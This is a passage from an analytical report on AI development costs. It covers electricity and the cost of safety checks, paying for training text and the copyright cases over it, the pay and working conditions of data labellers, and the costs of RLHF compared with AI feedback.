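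The pledge is also weaker for leased sites. Anthropic makes these commitments directly only where it works with partners to develop data centres for its own use. Where it leases space in existing ones, it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. Since it rents a lot of computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, the value of the pledge depends on how many of those sites it treats as its own. In March, large technology companies made a similar promise at the White House to pay their own way, but that pledge isn't legally binding either.

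Developers could afford to keep such promises. By one estimate, a new gas plant cost about $3,000 per kilowatt in early 2026. At that price, enough capacity for the one-gigawatt site and its cooling would cost $3.4 billion, adding 9% to the $38 billion, and the owner would buy less power from the grid.

### Does electricity affect the choice of safety technique?

Suppose the one-gigawatt site only answers requests, and the developer adds a safety check that increases the computation by 3%. The check uses $18 million of electricity a year, and its share of all the site's costs, including chips and buildings, is $255 million. If the price of electricity doubled, the check would cost $273 million, about as much as a check that added 3.2% to the computation at the old price. A developer willing to pay for the check before the increase would almost certainly still pay for it afterward.

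A short exchange with a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, according to Ostrovsky, so a check that adds 3% to that would use 18 kilowatt-hours over a million exchanges. That is less than the average American household uses in a day, and it would cost about $1.50. AI agents working through long tasks use much more energy per request, but the check still adds the same small percentage.

A shortage of power matters more than the price, because a shortage limits how many chips a developer can run. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have held back AI companies, which have turned to gas turbines on their own sites. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, used them to open a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis in 122 days, though nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. A power shortage can therefore delay a data centre without stopping it, and a developer in a hurry will pay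 a lot to shorten the delay.

If the site is already using all the power it can get, the 3% check reduces the number of answers it can produce by about 2.9%. Anthropic earned $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the lost sales could be as much as $1.7 billion a year. The true figure could be lower and still be many times the $18 million electricity bill.

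The loss would be the same if the developer had plenty of power but too few chips. So a power shortage gives developers a reason to prefer safety techniques that need less computation. For example, instead of having a second large model check every answer, they might use a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads signals the model already computes. The shortage doesn't give them a reason to cut safety work before other uses of the chips.

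Electricity may more clearly affect when safety work happens. Grid operators are starting to offer quicker connections to data centres that agree to use less power at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could take another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. A developer under such an agreement would probably pause experiments, including safety experiments, before turning customers away.

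## Who pays for the text that models learn from?

Developers pay for their chips and electricity but get most of their training text for free. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that nobody has filtered for copyright status, personal information or quality, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from Common Crawl and digitised books, and *Common Corpus* (2025) describes nearly all later language models as following the same approach. Collecting, cleaning and filtering the text has become one of the main costs of training, but that money goes to the developer's own staff and computers, not to the people who wrote the text.

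The habit of not paying for training text came from universities. Lee (2025) explains in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training* that copyright law is lenient towards academic research and that early models had little commercial value. Payment would also be hard to organise, because few web pages identify their author in a form a computer can read, let alone provide a way to pay them.

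### What it would cost to pay people to write it

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what training text would cost if developers had to pay people to write it. For each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they compared the cost of training the model with the cost of producing its training text again from scratch. They estimated training costs using Cottier and colleagues' method.

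Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept their estimate of what it would cost to pay people to write the training text low. They assume that writers produce 30 words a minute, a slow typing speed that leaves no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At these rates, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, though its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. Even so, the text for every model would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. Kandpal and Raffel give the range as 10 to 1,000 times. The figure for GPT-4 is 300 times, while the figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times, well outside that range.

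Their method is simple enough to apply to another model:

$$\text{cost of text} = \frac{\text{words}}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85$$

Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or 27 trillion words by the common rule of thumb that an English token is three quarters of a word. Writing that many words would take 15 billion hours and cost about $58 billion, roughly ten months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

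The ratio of text cost to training cost depends on the Qwen 3 model chosen. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The smallest Qwen 3 model has 0.6 billion parameters, so it needed about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At $2 an hour for chips running at a quarter of their peak, as in the earlier example, this costs about $290,000, and the text would cost 200,000 times as much. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would cost about $485 million to train on the same text, and the ratio would fall to 120. Both costs rise in proportion to the amount of text, so that amount doesn't affect the ratio. The range of 10 to 1,000 therefore mostly reflects how large the 64 models were and what computing cost at the time.

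The ratio is smaller still because a company can use one dataset for a whole family of models and spends far more on experiments than on the final training run. If the final run accounts for a tenth of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, then text that costs 300 times as much as the run costs 30 times as much as all the research compute, and would still be by far the largest expense.

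### Is replacement cost what developers owe?

Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an equally useful dataset, but they price one of equal size. Their estimate could therefore be too high, because a developer paying by the word wouldn't commission spam or near-identical product pages. It might also reuse the text it bought. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times did little harm to quality, and a quarter of Qwen 3's text would cost $14 billion. On the other hand, useful writing costs more than typing, and the *Britannica* comparison suggests that the estimate could be too low by a factor of several hundred.

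Even an accurate replacement cost wouldn't settle what developers owe, since people normally pay for access to a text, not for the labour of writing it again. Kandpal and Raffel discuss an engineer who learns a programming technique from a blog post and is promoted. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. One reply is that a model, unlike the engineer, answers questions for millions of people who would otherwise have visited the blog. But that reply bases the debt on lost readers, which has little to do with how long the post took to write. Someone who wrote a forum comment ten years ago has probably lost nothing, while news publishers may have lost a lot. Their page views from Google Search fell 34% in a year, according to figures in TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*, though the figures don't show how much of the fall AI caused.

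If the aim is to keep people writing, payment should go to those who would otherwise stop, and the labour that went into old text is a poor measure of how much to pay them. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is good evidence that the industry relies on an enormous amount of unpaid work, but much weaker evidence of how much, if anything, the industry owes for it.

### What developers pay for licences

The few known prices come from deals with large publishers. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, more than $250 million over five years, and Meta agreed to pay it up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Meta's deal allows it to train on News Corp's archives and use current articles in its products. For comparison, $50 million is 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

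Most deals have no published price, including the one between Google and CNN, and many don't clearly cover training. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, finds that newer ones cover training less often. Publishers increasingly sell the right to show fresh news in a chatbot's answers. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had long relied on its legal right to copy, first paid a news publisher in November 2026. The deal let Claude display the Associated Press's results on the night of the US midterm elections.

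A developer that already has a copy of a publisher's archive has little reason to buy it, but the publisher can still withhold future articles. IT之家's *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic 首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* reports that some publishers had blocked Anthropic's web crawlers to get it to negotiate. Such payments for news are a cost of answering users, and none of the money goes to the people who wrote old web pages.

### The price of pirated books

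Anthropic's largest known payment for text is the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a class action by authors. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. A judge gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each before legal fees, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that payments to authors began in November.

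The settlement is a penalty for how Anthropic obtained the books, and it gives the company no licence for future training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it can train on lawfully bought copies of the same titles. Deven Desai, a professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, put the average price of a book at about $20 and said the company should have bought them. Copies of all 482,000 would have cost less than $10 million. If the case had gone to trial, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 a work, the legal maximum given in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. The price of a book to a developer therefore varies enormously:

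| What the developer pays for | Cost per book |
|---|---|
| A bought copy | about $20 |
| Typing a 70,000-word novel, by Kandpal and Raffel's method | $150 |
| Anthropic's settlement | about $3,000 |
| Maximum statutory damages | $150,000 |

Anthropic could afford the settlement, which equals about two weeks of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. It still faces other claims, including from music publishers who are seeking more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That amount is about the legal maximum for each song.

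### Where US courts stand

In the United States, whether developers must pay for training text depends on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the work's market. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that no court has settled the question for AI in general.

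In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence that the output of its models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books to train models without permission will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay copyright holders.

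On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that used summaries from the legal service Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished this tool from models that generate new text, so chatbot developers may still win their own cases. On 4 September OpenAI asked a New York court to rule that its training on news articles was fair use. The court had not decided by early November.

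Judges disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm, which matters a great deal for the future price of text. The Third Circuit counted it, but Judge Chhabria considered the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law required one. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) warns that the terms of existing licences may become evidence in these cases. A developer that buys a licence may help prove that a market exists and so raise the price of text it hasn't licensed. That gives developers a reason to pay only for things they can't copy, or to describe a deal as covering display without mentioning training.

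### Do lawsuits make developers hide their training data?

Outside safety researchers need to know what text a model was trained on to check whether its developer removed dangerous material as promised, or whether that text included the questions in a safety test. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models and datasets, observes in *The Common Pile v0.1* that companies warning of their models' knowledge of weapons had disclosed nothing about how they filter such information out of the training text.

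EleutherAI argues that the lawsuits have hardly changed where developers get text but have drastically reduced what they reveal about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used to describe their training data in some detail, but disclosure fell for models released from 2023 on. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that they could not publish because of lawsuits. These accounts are the most direct evidence available, but they are second-hand and come from a group that campaigns for openness.

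Developers may also keep their training data secret because of competition, rather than fear of lawsuits. The timing fits both explanations, since the first big lawsuits arrived just as chatbots became valuable products. In 2025 the developer xAI sued to block a California law that requires summaries of training data from January 2026, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. But arguments made in court probably understate the fear of lawsuits, because a company can ask a judge to protect a trade secret but can hardly ask for protection from being caught infringing copyright. Small open developers publish their data in full, but they have few commercial secrets to protect and often use text that carries little legal risk, so their openness also fits both explanations.

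Disclosure laws have achieved little so far. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google responded to California's law with short, vague statements. Anthropic gave the most detail, but still too little for an outsider to check how it had treated copyrighted or personal material. The European Union also requires a summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one by March 2026, although several small open-source teams had.

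Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine developers that break its rule on disclosing training data. Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Anthropic's current revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion a year, more than the book settlement. A developer could still prefer to pay the fine if it expects disclosure to lead to larger copyright claims.

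### Who could afford to pay?

If developers had to pay for all their text, the largest could most easily afford it. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of text for ten recent models with the annual revenue of the companies that made them. The text cost more than 10% of revenue at eight companies and more than total revenue at three. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs about $94,000 at the chip prices used above, but commissioning the text would cost $1.6 billion, which a university could not afford.

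Having to pay for training text would barely affect many academic safety researchers, because they study models that somebody else has already trained. It would affect those who change the pre-training text to see how this alters a model's behaviour. They could use openly licensed text instead. EleutherAI and its partners, including Kandpal and Raffel, spent two years collecting eight terabytes of it and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models. These performed about as well as similar models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. However, one was trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen 3, so experiments on such models may miss behaviour that appears only in much larger ones.

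The form of payment matters as much as the amount. A flat fee of $50 million a year excludes every university, but a researcher with no revenue would pay nothing under the revenue royalty that Kandpal and Raffel suggest. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses.

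Researchers may not have to pay. The US Copyright Office considers non-commercial research likely to be fair use if the model doesn't reproduce the works. But a university or volunteer group may be unable to afford a lawsuit, even one it would win. According to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*, pressure from rightsholders drove EleutherAI's Pile, a standard dataset for researchers, offline. The Pile contained the same collection of pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business, but researchers lost a dataset that anyone could inspect.

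## Who does the human labelling, and what are they paid?

Developers get most of their web text for free, but they have to pay people to judge a model's answers or write better ones. They often buy this work from labelling companies, which recruit workers online, usually as independent contractors.

Suppose a developer finds that its model misreads commercial leases. It orders data about leases from a labelling company, which recruits lawyers and gives them instructions. The lawyers complete small tasks on the company's website. The company checks their work and sends it to the developer, which uses it to train or test the model. Some labelling companies recruit under other names. Surge AI uses DataAnnotation, and Scale AI uses Outlier and Remotasks.

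Software does much of the hiring. At Mercor, a labelling company founded in 2023, an AI system interviews candidates by video for 20 minutes, according to *Mercor*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the news site Bianet.

### From comparing answers to writing the test

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who ranked the model's answers and wrote some example answers of their own. Most of that work needed careful reading more than specialist knowledge. As models improved, developers needed people with specialist knowledge, because an ordinary reader who can pick the clearer of two emails may not know which of two legal memos gets the law right.

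Developers also began to ask for more than comparisons. Alex Ratner, who runs the data company Snorkel AI, told Reuters that they had moved beyond simpler labelling and wanted harder data. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion* describes experts who design scenarios, tasks and rubrics (lists of scoring rules). A lawyer might write a task ("find the risks to the tenant in this lease"), a model answer, and a rubric that awards three points for spotting a hidden rent increase and deducts five for inventing a clause.

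An AI model can then use the rubric to grade as many attempts as the developer likes. If the lawyer charges $400 an hour and takes five hours, the task costs $2,000, or 20 cents per attempt over 10,000 attempts. This is partly why developers can afford people who charge this much.

Labelling companies also sell simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes buying Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some cases. Ratner expects all useful training data to need some human input and a lot of automation, though his company sells that combination.

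### What the labelling companies earn and keep

The labelling company Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to contractors. About 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

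Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That would be about $410 million for the first half of the year, leaving about $205 million for its own staff, computing and profit.

The larger figures in the news are usually annualised, meaning the latest month's sales are multiplied by twelve. Foody announced in November that Mercor had reached $3 billion a year, based on $250 million of sales in its latest month, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. For a company growing this fast, the annualised figure is far above what it has earned in any year.

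| Company and period | Gross revenue | Kept after paying contractors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614m | about $205m | company documents and reported payout share |
| Handshake, April 2026, annualised | $1.1bn | about $450m | Sacra's estimate |
| Surge AI, 2025 | $1.4bn | unknown | press report |
| Scale AI, 2025 | just under $1bn | unknown | company statement |

Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and moved into AI training in 2025. Handshake's figures come from Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* (2026). The Information similarly reports nearly $1 billion a year from AI training alone, up from $550 million in January. The Surge figure, from *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), is the least certain in the table, but it is consistent with the $1.2 billion that *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest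 billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) reports for 2024.

Scale AI was the best-known labelling company until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its founder. Several of Meta's rivals then stopped using it, presumably because a labelling company learns what its customers' models are bad at. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Scale says its revenue still rose from $870 million in 2024, but also that the company has shifted towards building AI applications for large companies and government. So an unknown part of its revenue comes from work other than labelling. Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that in 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers better.

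Mercor expects to keep much more of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct cost of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company forecasts 56% by 2030. At that margin, no more than 44 cents of each dollar could go to contractors, compared with about 67 cents now. Their hourly pay needn't fall even if their share does, because a company can sell a finished dataset or practice environment many times after paying for the labour once.

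### What the workers earn

The top advertised rates are high even for professionals. Recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Sacra puts Mercor's average rate above $85 an hour.

Hourly rates are a poor guide to a worker's income because most contractors work few hours. Sacra reports that more than 30,000 contractors work for Mercor in a typical week. If they shared the $410 million equally, each would have earned about $525 a week in the first half of 2026, or roughly six hours' pay at $85 an hour. The real average could be lower, since both of Sacra's figures are minimums.

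Foody claims a far larger workforce, writing that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If five million people had shared the $410 million, they would have earned an average of $82 each in six months. Even allowing for the company's growth since June, most of them can't be doing much paid work.

At the bottom of the range, *TIME* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid their employer, an outsourcing company called Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered benefits, supervisors and running costs. Even by Sama's figures, a lawyer on $400 an hour would earn at least 100 times as much as any of these workers. The work ended in 2022, so it is a poor guide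 to what similar workers earn now.

Scale AI says it has paid contributors $1 billion in total and collected 15 billion human decisions. That is about 7 cents per decision, though most of these were probably quick judgements, very different from writing a legal rubric.

### Conditions of work

Actual pay can fall well below the advertised rate, mainly because workers wait unpaid for tasks. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria joined a project for a leading AI developer and at first billed 20 hours a week. Then the client cut the time allowed for each task, and workers who ran over lost their pay for that task. The workforce also tripled. In her last two weeks, Victoria billed three hours in total and spent many unpaid hours refreshing the page for new tasks. Someone who earns $85 for an hour of tasks but waits four hours to get them earns $17 an hour overall.

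Projects can also end without warning. Deniz, another of Bianet's interviewees, worked for two years in a team of 30 for the Russian company Yandex, which pays experts less than Mercor does but has a reputation for stability. The whole team learned by email that the project was over.

These are two anonymous accounts, and people who are content have less reason to talk to a reporter. Bianet acknowledges that some workers thrive. It also cites research led from Utrecht University, which found that unpredictable work contributes to distress and burnout. That research mainly covered low-paid workers doing simple tasks, and experts with other sources of income may cope better.

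The court cases cover more workers, although most of the public information is allegations. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports a lawsuit claiming that Surge AI wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors, who in California lack employees' rights to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks. Clarkson, the law firm that brought the case, says in *AI taskers and trainers* that it filed a similar one against Scale AI in December 2024. Clarkson, which represents the workers and so gives only their side, also alleges that Surge requires unpaid training and gives workers almost no say over their projects, pay or deadlines.

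In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about misclassification, unpaid waiting, screen monitoring and psychological harm, Bianet reports. The settlement equals a little over 1% of the company's 2025 revenue. Some companies try to keep such disputes out of court. In June 2026, a hiring start-up that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a Texas judge to send a misclassification case to private arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

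Monitoring also puts workers at risk because the records can leak. Contractors sued after a 2026 security breach at Mercor exposed their personal data. According to Bianet, the exposed material included recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Meta paused its work with Mercor over the breach and had not resumed it by July. Developers have a much stronger reason to drop a supplier that might leak their training plans than one that leaves workers waiting without pay, since unpaid waiting may even make the data cheaper.

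The most harmful labelling work is done for safety, because people have to read and label a lot of abusive text to build a classifier that recognises it. The workers in Kenya read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture, and one told *TIME* that he had recurring visions afterwards. Sama said counselling was available, but workers said they got too little help. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' employees seriously and had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty. Sama ended the contracts eight months early.

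Workers made similar complaints about Scale AI in one of the lawsuits. Scale told the news site TechCrunch in January 2025 that it warned workers about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered health programmes. A right to opt out may be of little use to a contractor who has no other tasks and earns nothing while waiting.

### Does labelling cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. If that ratio held across developers' whole budgets, human judgement would be the scarce input, and the high price of chips would matter less to safety than earlier sections suggest.

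One estimate divides the combined 2024 revenue of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, by the compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. The compute figure covers only the final training runs, as the source states. The estimate therefore compares a year of labelling for all purposes with a small part of a year's computing.

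The labelling total includes data for failed experiments and for models that developers never released. It also includes the labelling companies' sales to customers that trained none of the six models Zhu and Kang name, such as Google and the US military, which uses Scale AI.

A fairer ratio uses all research compute:

$$\frac{\text{labelling}}{\text{research compute}} = \frac{\text{labelling}}{\text{final runs}} \times \frac{\text{final runs}}{\text{research compute}}$$

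Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs used 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share held for the other developers, the ratio of labelling cost to compute cost would fall from 3.1 to about 0.3. With MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the highest they found, it would be 0.7, so labelling would cost less than compute in both cases.

Revenue figures also indicate that AI companies spend less on labelling than on research compute. In 2024, Scale AI took in $870 million and Surge AI $1.2 billion, while Mercor's revenue was still small, for a total of about $2.1 billion. OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research compute that year. Even if OpenAI had bought every label these companies sold, it would have spent 42 cents on labelling for each dollar of research compute. The ratio for the industry must be lower, because Google, Meta, Anthropic and others also had large computing budgets.

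This calculation leaves out smaller suppliers and people whom developers employ directly. Including Turing, which had revenue of $300 million in 2024 by Sacra's estimate, would raise the figure from 42 cents to 48. For labelling to match OpenAI's research compute alone, the omitted work would have to cost $2.9 billion, more than the combined revenue of Scale and Surge.

Labelling companies have grown quickly since then, but so has spending on compute. Mercor received about $560 million from model developers in the first half of 2026. In the same months, Anthropic alone spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use, and Mercor's receipts were 9% of that figure. The latest annual or annualised revenues of all four companies, counting Mercor's as $3 billion, total about $6.5 billion, which is less than Anthropic's compute bill of $9.9 billion for a single quarter.

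Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The labelling companies' combined revenue can't have grown that much. It was $2.1 billion in 2024, so 88-fold growth would imply only $24 million the year before, yet Scale AI alone had taken in more than $600 million by the end of 2023, judging from what it told Forbes. Zhu and Kang say that the 88-fold figure is mostly due to Mercor. They may have averaged the companies' growth rates, which would give a tiny start-up as much weight as Scale.

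Zhu and Kang's two case studies compare hypothetical data costs with only part of the compute cost. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 to train with reinforcement learning on 140,000 examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would have cost $100 if a person had written it, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 examples, which they price at about $60,000. Both projects started from already-trained models, and the compute figures leave out that earlier training. Zhu and Kang also don't know what either developer paid for its examples. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, ten times their hypothetical $14 million.

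Zhu and Kang argue that their conclusion would hold even if their price for data were wrong by a factor of ten. That is true of their two case studies as they set them up, but counting all research compute can also change the compute side of the comparison by a factor of ten. They are right that labelling can cost more than one stage of training, and they sensibly suggest that people who track AI inputs also track spending on human data.

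### How much of the work serves safety?

No labelling company publishes separate figures for safety, and much of the work can't be divided cleanly between safety and usefulness. An early Anthropic dataset gives one indication of safety's share. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 118,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were and 44,000 of how harmful they were, so 27% of the comparisons were about harm. The share was probably lower elsewhere, because Anthropic's researchers were working on safety at a company founded to pursue it.

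Safety's share of spending on human labelling has probably fallen since 2022, because much of the new money pays for professional skills. Mercor advertises that it can test models on work from hundreds of occupations, and coding is one of Snorkel's biggest areas of demand. Scale AI lists red-teaming among its services, but doesn't disclose how much of it the company sells.

Safety's share of labelling spending also depends on how one counts work that serves both safety and commercial purposes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $100 million on labelling: $10 million on dangerous requests, $30 million on experts who correct medical and legal advice, and $60 million on coding. Safety accounts for at most 10% of the budget if one counts only what the developer would save by ignoring it, because customers want correct advice anyway. It accounts for 40% if one counts all the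 work that a developer concerned only with safety would still need. The lower figure is the better measure of what safety adds to the bill.

Labelling meant only for safety can be very cheap. *TIME* put OpenAI's contracts with Sama at about $200,000 in total, which would buy 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. At $85 an hour, the same work would have cost about $1.4 million, less than 0.03% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. OpenAI was smaller when it signed the contracts, but a frontier developer today could pay such workers many times more, and give them proper psychological care, for a tiny share of its budget. Low pay for this work is therefore weak evidence that developers can't afford safety. Pay was probably low because the workers had few alternatives and the buyer had little reason to offer more, so some of the burden of making the model safer fell on the people who had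 to read the worst of the text.

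## Did cost drive the move from human labels to AI feedback?

Instead of paying people to compare a model's answers, a developer can have another AI model compare them. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it otherwise works like RLHF. At 2023 prices, an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one. The lower price may have encouraged the switch, but the saving was tiny compared with a frontier developer's budget, and AI labels were of little use until models could judge answers well.

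### What each step of RLHF costs

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. For InstructGPT, these covered about 13,000 prompts.

The developer then collects comparisons. The model writes several answers to each prompt and workers judge which are better, so the main cost is labour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that this stage used about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at once, to get more comparisons from each hour of work. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36.

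Next, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. This takes compute but no further labour. OpenAI limited the compute by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a model with 175 billion. A reward model with 175 billion parameters would have used much more compute, and its training could be unstable.

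Finally, the developer trains the main model using the reward model. The main model answers new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift into strange, poorly written text that still scores well. This stage needs no human labels, but it needs the most compute because the developer has to run several models together and keep generating new answers.

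Even so, the training took little compute. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. Learning from example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, including some extra training to limit drops in standard test scores. Together, the two runs used 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to pre-train GPT-3. At $2 an hour per chip, with chips running at a quarter of their peak speed as in earlier examples, they would cost about $13,000. OpenAI's experiments added to this, but it reports that all the data collection and computing, including experiments, cost a fraction of what it spent on training GPT-3.

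OpenAI did not publish what it spent on labelling. If each ranking took ten minutes and labour cost $20 an hour (both figures are invented), the 33,000 rankings would have cost $110,000, more than eight times as much as the two training runs. On those assumptions, anyone trying to make RLHF cheaper would have looked at the labels first.

### The price of a million comparisons

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated the cost of having a person choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. Google's commercial labelling service charged about 11 cents for every 50 words a worker had to read. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so each human label cost 67 cents.

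For the AI label, they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, which were 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand tokens written. The model read 830 tokens, wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, and then did it all again with the two summaries in the opposite order:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

The same prices give the bill for a million comparisons under several arrangements:

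| Who labels | Cost of one million comparisons |
|---|---|
| People | $670,000 |
| AI, judging each pair in both orders | $57,000 |
| AI, judging each pair once | $29,000 |
| AI, judging in both orders and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time | $170,000 |
| AI, judging in both orders, plus people on 50,000 of the pairs | $91,000 |

These prices date from September 2023 and exclude the cost of training workers and setting up the AI labeller. The gap would be about the same for longer texts, because both sellers charged by length. It shrinks to a factor of four if the AI model reasons at length before it decides. It is far larger for expert work. If a specialist on $85 an hour takes ten minutes over a comparison, the label costs about $14, roughly 250 times as much as the AI label.

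### Did the cheaper labels work as well?

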